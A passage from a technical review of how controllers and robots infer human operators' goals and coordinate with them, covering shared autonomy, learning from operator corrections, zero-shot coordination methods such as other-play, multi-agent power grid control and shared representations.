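A person who wants A has to put their block at the side, while for a person who wants B the side and the top are equally good. A robot that expects people to act as if alone therefore assumes that someone who wants B chooses the side half the time, so a block placed there at most doubles the odds of A. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in A, its belief rises to only 0.33. It still considers B more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot becomes more confident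 in B and adds one at the side. It builds B either way, however rational it assumes the person to be. The first officer at Nagoya was in a similar situation, because pushing on the wheel did not cancel the autopilot's trim commands.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that people choose actions partly to communicate. Someone who wants B can place a block on top just as well, so a block on the side can signal A. The robot can then identify A from one side block, whatever its starting belief, provided the person is rational enough to follow this reasoning. The method is optimal in games where every goal has an action that distinguishes it from the other goals and is as good as any other for reaching it. Checking for such actions takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

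But people may not follow the convention. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses what happens when a machine learns from people using the wrong model of how they behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that a robot which interprets actions as signals may be more sensitive to such errors. They reply that it also responds more readily to the person, who therefore has more control over the outcome. They tested the method only by calculation on the block example, without participants. Operators would probably need to learn the convention in training, and a button for declaring the goal might then be simpler.

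### How fast two learners can coordinate

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly a person and an assistant can learn to work together over T rounds if they start with no agreed code for communicating the goal. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward.

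They measure regret, the gap between a target and the total reward the pair earned. The target is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With their algorithms, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the guaranteed average gap per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). Cutting that average to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree beforehand on what sequences of human actions mean, regret grows roughly as T^(1/2), and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

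The result is useful for control rooms because it shows the value of agreeing on a code in advance. Its guarantee does not apply there, because it also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which no dispatcher will do.

### Adjusting the operator's own commands

In shared autonomy, the machine adjusts the operator's commands before they reach the equipment. Under a widely used rule from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the system estimates the value of every possible action, given the situation and the operator's input. It then carries out the action closest to that input among those with a high enough value.

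Suppose steering 10° left has a value of 3, 20° left a value of 8 and 40° left a value of 10, and the system accepts any action worth at least 70% of the best. If the user steers 10° left, the system steers 20° left, the closest acceptable action, even though 40° has a higher value. The user keeps some influence over the result, and the system doesn't need an explicit list of goals. The researchers tested this rule with simulated pilots and real users in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and with real users flying a quadrotor.

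Someone has to choose the 70% threshold, and its effect on the user is hard to predict. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek et al., 2021) limits the number of interventions instead. In one version, the agent can intervene a fixed number of times, after which every user command goes through. In another, the agent is penalized for each intervention, and training raises the penalty when interventions are too frequent and lowers it when they are rare. Both versions did better than the 2018 rule with simulated users in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros. A fixed limit would be a poor choice for a surgical robot, because a dangerous movement can do just as much harm after the limit is reached.

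#### Training the belief and the policy together

Newer systems make the amount of help depend on how sure they are of the goal. BRACE, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) describe in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, mixes the human command h with an expert policy's command w:

a = (1 − γ)h + γw

BRACE updates its belief about the user's target with a noisily rational model, in which inputs that point away from a target make that target less likely. A second network receives the whole belief, not just the most likely target, and sets γ, the share of control that goes to the machine (not the discount factor). Training adjusts both parts to improve performance on the task.

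On recorded cursor movements, the model picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. Because early guesses are wrong about one time in four, BRACE starts with little help. In the user study, γ averaged 0.28 at the beginning of a movement and later rose to 0.74.

Twelve participants steered a cursor past obstacles with a game controller. They reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 89.8% with the 2018 rule, 86.8% when they set the level of help themselves, and 72.1% without help. The average time fell from 8.4 seconds without help to 3.3 seconds with BRACE. The screen showed which target BRACE had inferred and how much it was helping, so participants could see when it had inferred the wrong target. A few still preferred to steer alone.

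Farhadi and colleagues also tested BRACE on a simulated two-joint arm, where it doubled the number of targets reached per minute. The "pilot" in that test was the expert policy with random noise added, so the result shows that BRACE can smooth out a noisy signal but is little evidence that it can infer a person's intentions.

Joint training may impair mutual understanding because it shapes the controller's belief about the operator's goal to produce good actions, which does not necessarily make that belief accurate. Designers who display the belief should first check that targets shown as 90% likely are correct about 90% of the time.

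#### Treating a command as evidence

Mixing two commands can also produce one that neither side wants. If a surgeon steers around a blood vessel to the left and the software steers around it to the right, the average goes straight through. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, avoid simple averaging by treating the joystick command u as a noisy measurement of the action a that the user intends:

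p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a)

The prior p(a) comes from a vision-language-action model, a large network that converts camera images and spoken instructions into robot movements. Suppose this model predicts a 10° turn with a variance of 4 and the user commands 20°. If the system gives the command a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 18°, and with a variance of 16 it is 12°. The variance assigned to the command therefore sets how much authority the user has. When the model assigns high probability to two routes, the user's command can shift the result towards one of them instead of producing a compromise.

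Assistron moves the arm by itself between objects and hands over to the user when the gripper is about to grasp or release something, which is where such models often fail. The user can also step in at any time. Seventeen able-bodied novices used it to open a drawer and put away four objects:

| | Joystick alone | Assistron | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of subtasks completed | 96.3% | 91.3% | 13.7% |
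| Average time | 305.9 s | 324.5 s | Ran out of time |

With Assistron, participants needed to give joystick or voice input for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds. They reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but also less trust. People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time, which is more encouraging for assistive robotics than for surgery or grid control, where the operators are already skilled.

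Song and colleagues point out that their method assumes the user's corrections resemble actions the model might have produced. Operators are most likely to break this assumption when they have information the software lacks, as when an air traffic controller knows that a military area is about to become active. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and returning full control to the operator.

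### Helping without guessing the goal

A controller can avoid misreading the operator's goal by not inferring it. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) built an assistant for a simulated lander that does not use any information about where the user wants to go. The assistant takes over if the lander comes too close to an obstacle. Otherwise, it passes on the user's commands and blocks only those that oppose what the safety policy would do. In a study with 20 participants, this significantly raised the rate at which people completed manoeuvres. The results also suggested that people's own control skill improved, although long-term help can weaken it.

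A second approach keeps the person's options open by maximising their empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens later. *AvE* (2020) adds empowerment to the 2018 rule for Lunar Lander, on the reasoning that a stable spacecraft is easier for the player to steer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough horizon, maximising empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward across the goals they might have.

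Helping on average across possible goals is of little use to a dispatcher who has one particular goal. A dispatcher who opens a line for maintenance removes options deliberately, so a controller that maximised options would work against that decision, as would one that considered only line loading. Safety limits suit control rooms better because engineers can state most of them in advance. But a controller given only the limits cannot choose between two safe remedies, and operators often want help with that choice.

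### Learning from corrections

Operators also reveal what they want when they override a controller. A correction is unusually informative because it shows both the action the controller proposed and the one the operator preferred in the same situation.

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) uses such pairs to train a controller for a local distribution grid. The controller switches capacitor banks and dispatches batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. Before each action takes effect, a simulation predicts the resulting voltages. If any would leave the permitted range, a correction module first tries switching a capacitor bank and then adjusts the batteries. For example, if a voltage is 0.01 too low and every 10 kilovars of reactive power raises it by 0.001, the module adds 100 kilovars.

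Training then uses the pair in two ways. The rejected action gets a reward at least a fixed margin below that of the corrected one, so the controller learns to value it less. The policy also pays a penalty that grows with the squared distance between its preferred action μ(s) and the correction aᴴ:

loss = usual loss + ω ‖μ(s) − aᴴ‖²

The weight ω sets how strongly the corrections influence the policy. After training, the researchers switched the module off and ran the policy for 50 simulated days on a 13-node test grid. No voltage readings exceeded the limits, while 0.36% to 2.82% did under four comparison policies. The trained policy's largest deviation was 4.89%, close to the 5% limit.

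Despite the paper's title, the corrections came from a module that follows rules meant to imitate an operator, not from a human. The module previews every action and applies the same logic each time. Akter and Nazaripouya have therefore shown that a policy can learn from consistent, well-founded corrections. Dispatchers will sometimes correct too late, disagree with one another or act on information that the controller lacks. For example, a dispatcher might keep rejecting a switching action because a repair crew is at the substation. If the controller's measurements don't include the crew, the controller may learn to avoid that action long after the crew has left. Logging a short reason with each override would let engineers remove such cases from the training data.

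### Where operator models go wrong

#### Errors that are not random

The noisily rational model needs a value for β, and a wrong one can do real damage. Suppose the air traffic controller in the first example has a β of 1 but the software assumes 2. Each wide turn then multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the software acts after two turns with a belief of 0.98. The correct belief is 0.88, which is low enough that the software should still have asked. With an assumed β of 0.5, it would wait for seven turns. Overestimating the operator's reliability therefore leads to confident mistakes, while underestimating it leads to extra questions. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an intermediate value worked best. A robot learns nothing from a person's behaviour if its model assumes that behaviour is random, and if the model assumes perfection, the robot cannot distinguish between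 goals that lead to the same best action.

Designers can estimate β from recordings, as Farhadi and colleagues did with 1,968 cursor movements, but this does not help with systematic errors. A dispatcher who never considers switching at an unfamiliar substation will look like someone who dislikes switching there. Models that imitate recorded behaviour, like those of Laidlaw and colleagues, can capture the habit, but they don't show whether the dispatcher would welcome a reminder.

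The true goal may also be missing from the list. Suppose the software considers only "save fuel" and "avoid risk", and the dispatcher opens a line for maintenance. That action might have a probability of 0.001 under the first goal and 0.0001 under the second. If the two goals started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives "save fuel" a probability of 0.91, although neither goal explains the action. To catch this error, the software also has to check whether the action was improbable under every goal. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that sees an action unlikely under all its hypotheses would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

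#### False beliefs about the system

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both sides see the true state of the world, and only the operator knows the goal. The model therefore cannot represent an operator who is mistaken about the state. In 2003, the operators did not call Rome until 03:11. Software that wrongly assumed they knew of the 15-minute limit on the Sils-Soazza line would have inferred from the delay that they cared little about losing the line. It might then have given the line less protection when the operators needed it to give more.

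Showing the operators the limit would be better than relying on the software to infer their beliefs along with their goals. To infer both, the software could consider four hypotheses, which combine whether the operators care about the line with whether they think they have 15 minutes or an hour. Waiting fits three of the four, so behaviour alone would not have settled the matter quickly. If the operators had still waited after seeing the limit, their choice would have been much better evidence of what they wanted, and if they had acted at once, the software would no longer have needed to guess. This argument is based on the structure of the model and still needs to be tested with operators.

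#### Operators who change

Beliefs can also become outdated. After four wide turns, the software has odds of 55 to 1 in favour of "wide". If a colleague who prefers tight separation then takes over, four tight turns only bring the odds back to even, and it takes four more to raise the probability of "tight" to 98%. Resetting the belief at each handover solves this problem, as does using a separate model for each operator, as personalised air traffic advisories do.

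Neither remedy accounts for an operator whose behaviour varies within a shift. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with memory of the session so far predicted people better than one that used only the current state, and suggest that such a model can adapt to different skill levels. A controller with this kind of model might detect that an operator has become slower or less accurate, and rely less on each action as a sign of what they want.

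The hardest case is an operator who changes in response to the controller. A dispatcher who learns that the software copies every override may start to override less, or may exaggerate corrections so that they have a lasting effect. The guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues hold when goals change from round to round, but only if the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. They also prove that learning has fundamental limits when goals can depend on earlier rounds. In practice, designers can train the controller with varied simulated partners, including some that adapt to it, and then watch how real operators' behaviour changes once they work with it.

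## Training a controller with simulated and human partners

Reinforcement learning takes far more trials than any operator could complete, so a controller that will work with people does most of its training with simulated partners. If those partners behave unlike people, the controller can learn to coordinate in ways that fail with human operators. The training methods come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in the same environment. In its collaborative form, all the agents receive the same reward.

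### Several agents and one reward

At each step, every agent receives an observation, which usually covers only part of the state, and chooses an action with its own policy. The next state depends on all N actions together. Training looks for the set of policies that maximises the shared total

J = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜᴺ)]

An assistance game is a two-player case in which only the person knows the reward.

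If the agents learn separately, each one's environment changes as the others learn. For example, the agent for the north of a grid might learn to ignore a certain overload because the southern agent always relieves it. If the southern agent later stops doing so, ignoring the overload becomes a mistake. Many methods therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, an extra network uses all the agents' observations and actions to estimate future reward. In service, the agents run without that network, and each acts on its own observation.

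Researchers use these methods for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to train agents that will run a system together, for example by each controlling a region of a grid, and will only work with partners from their own training run. The other is to train an agent to work with a person who took no part in the training. A high team score in simulation is good evidence that the agents can work with each other, but poor evidence that any of them can work with a person.

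### Private conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. In self-play, a policy trains with a copy of itself and soon settles on one of the 1-point levers, say lever 4, scoring 1 every time. Another training run may settle on lever 7, because only the random starting weights favour one over the other. Players from independent runs therefore match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

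Choosing lever 4 is a private convention that works for partners who arrived at it together, but an outsider cannot infer it. Anyone who reads the rules can pick out the 0.9 lever, so two players who both choose it for that reason score 0.9 every time.

A player can do best by choosing the odd lever without being confident that the partner reasons the same way. If the partner picks the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, the odd lever earns an average of 0.9q and each other lever earns (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is therefore better once q exceeds about 11%. Self-play never settles on it, because a policy that always matches its own copy can earn 1 with any other lever.

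When two similar trains meet at a passing loop on a single-track line, either can wait in the loop while the other runs through. Either arrangement works if everyone involved picks the same one.

Self-play has worked well in competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an opponent's mistake can only help in such games, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, a machine that assumes its partner will play perfectly tries for 8 points but gets 1 when the person chooses the worse branch.

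Unlike strangers in the lever game, operators have time to learn that their controller always chooses lever 4. But if engineers retrain it from a new random start, it may switch to lever 7, even with the same reward and simulator.

### Practising with imitated people

Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a model of human play in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and then used that network as the agent's partner in training.

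Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitated player scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Self-play agents tended to use only one of two cooking pots, so they stood waiting for soup from one pot while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept going round in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way.

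The benefit was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitated player could not do. Because the imitated player could not adapt, their own agent could not learn to make use of a partner who does.

The method assumes that the recorded people resemble the operators who will use the controller. The agent did worse in the two kitchens where the imitation was poor. Recordings from a control room would probably contain hardly any blackouts, so the imitation would be weakest during a blackout.

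### Practising with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitated player had helped because its behaviour was varied, rather than because it resembled people, but they thought this unlikely. Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got good results from variety alone in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

Their method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 self-play agents trained from different random starts. The researchers kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They froze all 96 and trained one new agent to perform as well as possible with all of them. Agents from different starts follow different conventions, and the earlier versions are less skilled. Since the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

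The team made far more deliveries when the controller's training included the unskilled early versions. When the test partner imitated a human, the team made 10.6 deliveries per game with those versions in training and 4.7 without them. When the partner acted at random, the team made 8.6 with them and 1.0 without.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing set of partners. Teams with the new agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to the agents trained through self-play and to one trained with a model that imitated human players. That model was built from five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had used, so a better imitation might have narrowed the gap.

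Fictitious co-play assumes that the collection of practice partners includes someone like the operator. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The co-play agent adds onions to the person's tomatoes, which makes a worthless soup, because its practice partners all pursued the same reward and had no preferences beyond that reward. A dispatcher who prefers redispatching to switching is the same kind of partner. The paper recommends adding partners with such preferences to the collection, even when the preferences lower the score.

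*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents on conventions chosen to differ from each other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only its agent averaged a higher score with people than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Of 5,000 situations that the agent met while playing with people, 2,349 fitted one convention with a probability above 50%. In the rest, no single convention stood out, so an agent that relied only on recognising its partner's convention would often have had no clear basis for choosing an action.

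### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, removes private conventions during training by shuffling labels. In each game, every agent sees the levers in a different random order, subject to the rule that only levers with the same payoff can change places. "Lever 4" then means something different to each player, and the only dependable match is the 0.9 lever. Formally, the agent maximises its average score over all the relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged:

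J = E over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and may give only brief hints about colour or number. One self-play agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took it to mean "play your second card". The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them during training.

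| Training | Score with its training partner | Score with a separately trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the training partner are almost identical, so they do not reveal the problem. The extra prediction task helped slightly more than other-play on its own, apparently because it ties an agent's behaviour to facts about the cards.

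Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so a high score with other software does not guarantee a high score with people.

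Other-play needs designers to list the symmetries in advance, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds that the original proof of its optimality was informal. Other-play also assumes that partners ignore labels as the controller does, which is doubtful in a control room. A substation's two busbars, the conductors that its lines connect to, may be electrically interchangeable, but dispatchers may expect a customary arrangement. Shuffling the busbars would train the controller to disregard a convention that its human partners already share.

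### Guiding one agent

Designers can also choose the convention themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that a person cannot practically guide every agent in a large system. Their method gives an additional goal to one agent and relies on its influence over the others. The total to maximise becomes

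U_total = U_task + U_extra

Suppose one player in the lever game gets a bonus of 0.1 for choosing lever 4. Matching on any of the nine levers still earns a task reward of 1, but matching on lever 4 now earns 1.1 in total, so both players have a reason to choose it. Similarly, a grid dispatcher might ask one regional agent to keep a substation in its usual arrangement, and the agents for the other regions would adapt.

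Liu and colleagues evaluated the method in Hanabi and in a simulated world of moving particles. The method depends on the other agents responding to the one that receives the guidance. Someone must also know which convention operators want and express it as a reward.

### Team score and the partner's opinion

A good team score does not mean that people liked working with the agent. In the Overcooked study by Strouse and colleagues, people clearly preferred agents trained with an imitated player to agents trained in a mixed population, although they made about as many deliveries with both.

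*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) examined what predicts people's preferences among AI teammates in a study of 241 Hanabi players. A pool of agents first played each other, 125 games per pairing, to measure how each one behaved. People then played with a selection of the agents and rated them on preference, trust, predictability and similar qualities. The score that a person and an agent reached together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Better predictors were the variety of the agent's actions, how well it played with other agents, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves.

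In Hanabi, an agent might discard a card it knows it could play as part of a clever plan, but its partner sees only a blunder. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should also discourage actions that people may perceive as irrational. A dispatcher might likewise see a blunder when a controller briefly raises the load on one line to relieve another.

Other-play shows the gap between how well an agent scores with its partners and how people rate it. One version had the highest average score with unrelated agents in the 2025 pool, 16.4 out of 25, and an earlier version raised people's scores in 2020. Yet Siu and colleagues included other-play partly because people were already known to rate it poorly.

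Newer work measures the partner's opinion separately. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses three studies with 409 participants in total to develop questionnaires on perceived cooperation. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learning agent trained by playing with the rule-based agent.

### A surgical robot trained with a simulated surgeon

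*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) tested whether teamwork learned with a simulated partner carries over to a person. The person and the robot each command a force on the same simulated instrument, which responds to the sum of the two forces. Together they must guide it past an obstacle to a goal.

During training, the human side came in two versions. In the learned version, a second policy trained together with the robot's. In the fixed version, a formula pulled the instrument along the planned path like a spring with a damper:

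f = K(p_ref − p) + D(v_ref − v)

Here p and v are the instrument's position and velocity, p_ref and v_ref are their planned values, and K and D set the strength of the pull. The researchers combined both versions with three learning methods. MADDPG and rMAPPO subtract points for going too near the obstacle, while the epigraph method treats the required clearance as a constraint.

They then froze the six resulting robot policies and replaced the simulated human with two real operators, who used a handheld stylus. Each operator made five attempts with each policy, for 60 attempts in all:

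| Method | Partner in training | Successful attempts | Average steps (limit 1,200) | Time with opposing forces | Time in collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 551 | 59% | 1.9% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 of 10 | 787 | 90% | 0% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 625 | 69% | 2.1% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 of 10 | 899 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 543 | 26% | 0% |
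| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | 668 | 94% | 0% |

With every method, the policy that had practised with a learned partner was slower and pushed against the operator more. A private convention between the learned partners could explain this for MADDPG and rMAPPO. In simulation, those pairs often pushed in opposite directions, as if the two sides had taken on different roles, and an operator would not know which role to play. This explains the epigraph result less well, because that pair pushed more in unison in simulation and its robot policy still opposed the operators 94% of the time.

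The fixed partner may also have had an advantage that has little to do with how people behave. The stylus cannot measure the force of the operator's hand, so the researchers estimated it from the stylus's movement, using a spring-and-damper formula of the same form as the fixed partner's. Policies trained with that partner had therefore practised with the kind of force they later received in the test.

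An attempt counted as a success if the instrument reached the goal, even if it collided with the obstacle on the way. Two of the policies with a perfect success rate spent about 2% of their time inside the obstacle, which would be unacceptable in surgery.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the learned partner is a computational training aid, "not a validated model of human neuromuscular behavior". The fixed formula is not a validated model either, since they tuned it to the task and did not fit it to operators. The same two operators also supplied the movements used to calibrate the stylus, and the test covered one obstacle and one trained copy of each policy. The researchers present the results as evidence of feasibility. Training both sides together can make a robot a worse partner for a person, so a jointly trained policy needs tests with operators before designers rely on how well it works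 with a simulated partner.

### Dividing a grid among agents

On a power grid, an agent's partners are mostly other agents, and the dispatcher supervises the whole team. Designers divide the work among agents because the number of possible switching actions grows very quickly with the size of the grid.

de Mol, Barbieri and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, give each region, such as a substation, its own agent. When any line exceeds 95% of its rating, every regional agent proposes a switching action and a coordinator picks one. Earlier designs chose the region first, so the coordinator had to guess what that region would then do.

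They tested several versions on simulated grids with 5 and 14 substations. In the hardest test, on the larger grid with random line outages, an agent that simulated every action one step ahead and took the best one kept the grid running for only 7.7% of the available time, compared with 4.3% for doing nothing. A learned coordinator with learned regional agents eventually did better. A learned coordinator that chose among proposals from one-step simulation did best, although some of its training runs did much worse than others.

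*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) divides the grid further, with one agent for each of its 20 power lines. Each agent receives data on its own line and information about its surroundings from a shared graph neural network, and a learned manager selects which agent acts. In ten test episodes, the grid ran for an average of about 21 out of 28 days (6,114 of 8,064 five-minute steps), compared with about two days without any action. Choosing an action took 0.19 seconds, compared with 2.56 seconds for a simulation-based expert system. The manager still needs data from the whole grid, which limits how far the design can scale.

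Railway dispatching is suited to the same division, with an agent for each train or section of track. However, these two studies cover only power grids, and neither involved human operators.

### Whether smaller decisions are easier to follow

De Mol and colleagues mention greater interpretability as one benefit of breaking a task into subtasks. This is plausible for the regional proposals. If a regional agent simulates its options and proposes the one that most reduces the highest line load, a dispatcher can check the proposal by running the same simulations.

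The coordinator is harder to follow. De Mol and colleagues also tried simple rules for this role, including one that gives priority to the substation nearest the worst overload. A dispatcher could easily learn such a rule, but on the harder tests the rules did worse than a learned coordinator, apparently because choosing a region requires looking further ahead. Dividing the problem has therefore made only the easier part readable, since a neural network still handles the difficult part.

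Following each agent separately can also give a false picture of the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a northern and a southern agent use three combinations of actions:

| Northern agent | Southern agent | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches at A | Switches at D | 30% |
| Switches at A | Switches at E | 30% |
| Switches at B | Switches at C | 40% |

The northern agent most often takes action A (60% of the time), and the southern agent most often takes action C (40%). A dispatcher comparing the two agents would expect to see A and C together, but this combination never occurs.

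In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) tested how well people understand what teams of agents with decentralized learned policies do. Their summary combines the agents' records into one diagram. Each node shows a task and the agents that did it, and arrows show which tasks had to come first. Tasks with no path of arrows between them have no known order. For comparison, they drew a separate diagram for each agent and placed these side by side.

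Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and what order the tasks had to follow. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the combined summary and 3.1 with the separate graphs. They rated the combined summary slightly higher for completeness, but not significantly higher for understanding or trust. Some of the improvement may come from the format, since participants saw the combined summary as a table and a short list of rules.

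In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions such as "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" The new explanations separated conditions that must hold from conditions that may be needed. For example, an answer could say that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be complete. Participants predicted the robots' behaviour much better with these explanations than with ones merged from the separate graphs. The merged explanations left out the uncertain conditions, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

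Both studies compare ways of explaining a team that already has divided control. They suggest that people who supervise such a team need an explanation of how the agents' actions fit together. That explanation can become too long to use. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the explanation contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain. The participants in both studies were not operators, and neither study shows whether one large controller would have been easier or harder to follow.

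## Giving operator and controller a shared representation

An explanation is hard to follow if the operator and the controller group situations differently. How each groups them depends on its representation, the way it encodes a situation, which preserves only some of the differences between situations. A dispatcher might think of an overload as "a maintenance problem", while a neural network encodes it as a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a latent space. The network's later layers calculate the action from that point, so situations at nearby points tend to get similar actions.

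An operator and a controller can agree on every action for months without agreeing on which situations are alike. Suppose the same line overloads on three occasions:

| Overload | Neighbouring line | Wind farm output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Out for maintenance | High |
| B | Out for maintenance | Low |
| C | In service | High |

Switching at a nearby substation solves all three, and both the dispatcher and the controller choose it. But the dispatcher sees A and B as the same problem, because maintenance caused both. The controller places A closer to C, because the wind farms load the grid in a similar pattern. Nobody notices this difference until A happens again with a faulty breaker at the substation. The dispatcher expects the controller to recommend putting the neighbouring line back into service early, as it would in B, but it recommends cutting wind output, as it would in C.

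*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a similar surprise with a robot arm that learns to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person guiding the arm always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, because it is hard to control everything at once. The robot learns to keep the cup upright, but it also learns that the distance to the laptop is unimportant. This becomes apparent only when the robot works alone and passes too close.

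### Training on the operator's display

Designers can give the network a picture that the operator also uses. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the solution space diagram, which shows the safe headings and speeds for one aircraft.

In this diagram, an arrow from the centre represents the aircraft's velocity. Its direction is the heading and its length is the speed. Two circles mark the lowest and highest speeds the aircraft can fly, so every possible instruction is a point in the ring between them. The software then shades the velocities that would bring the aircraft within 5 miles of another one. Seen from the first aircraft, the 5-mile circle around the second fills a cone of directions, whose half-angle θ depends on the distance between them:

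sin θ = 5 / distance

The cone's half-angle is about 7° at 40 miles and about 14° at 20 miles. The two aircraft will lose separation if their relative velocity points into the cone. Shifting the cone by the second aircraft's velocity converts it into headings and speeds that the air traffic controller can instruct. The unshaded part of the ring is safe.

van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on images of this diagram. Twelve university staff and students directed simulated traffic in four 20-minute runs. The networks learned from three runs and predicted each person's instructions in the fourth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, they averaged 0.76 for the direction of a change, 0.64 for its size and 0.52 for whether the person would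 change heading, change speed or send the aircraft straight to its exit point. The diagram therefore contains much of what people base these decisions on.

The diagram leaves out some of the information behind an operator's instructions. Some participants planned several steps ahead and deliberately steered an aircraft into the shaded zone of a distant one while they dealt with a closer conflict. The diagram shows only the next step, so the network received the same picture as the participant but not the plan that explained the instruction. The diagram also omits altitude, although Nunes and colleagues note that level changes are the most common way to resolve conflicts in en-route airspace. Adding detail to the diagram may help only a little. Kloosterman (2022), in *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, found that a larger solution space slightly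 improved predictions, but more colours did not necessarily improve them.

Even so, a shared display makes it easier to see what information the network lacks. If the diagram does not show that a military area is about to become active, an air traffic controller can conclude that the output of a network trained only on the diagram does not account for this. But two networks with the same diagram as input can learn to rely on different parts of it.

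### Named concepts that people can correct

A concept bottleneck model has a layer of named concepts between its input and its answer. The network first estimates how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, and then calculates the answer from those estimates alone. A grid controller's concepts might include "line out for maintenance" and "repair crew at the substation". If the network estimates 0.1 for the repair crew but the dispatcher knows that one has just arrived, the dispatcher can change the value to 1 and get a new recommendation. With an ordinary network, the dispatcher could only reject the advice. However, the dispatcher can only correct concepts that the designers thought to include.

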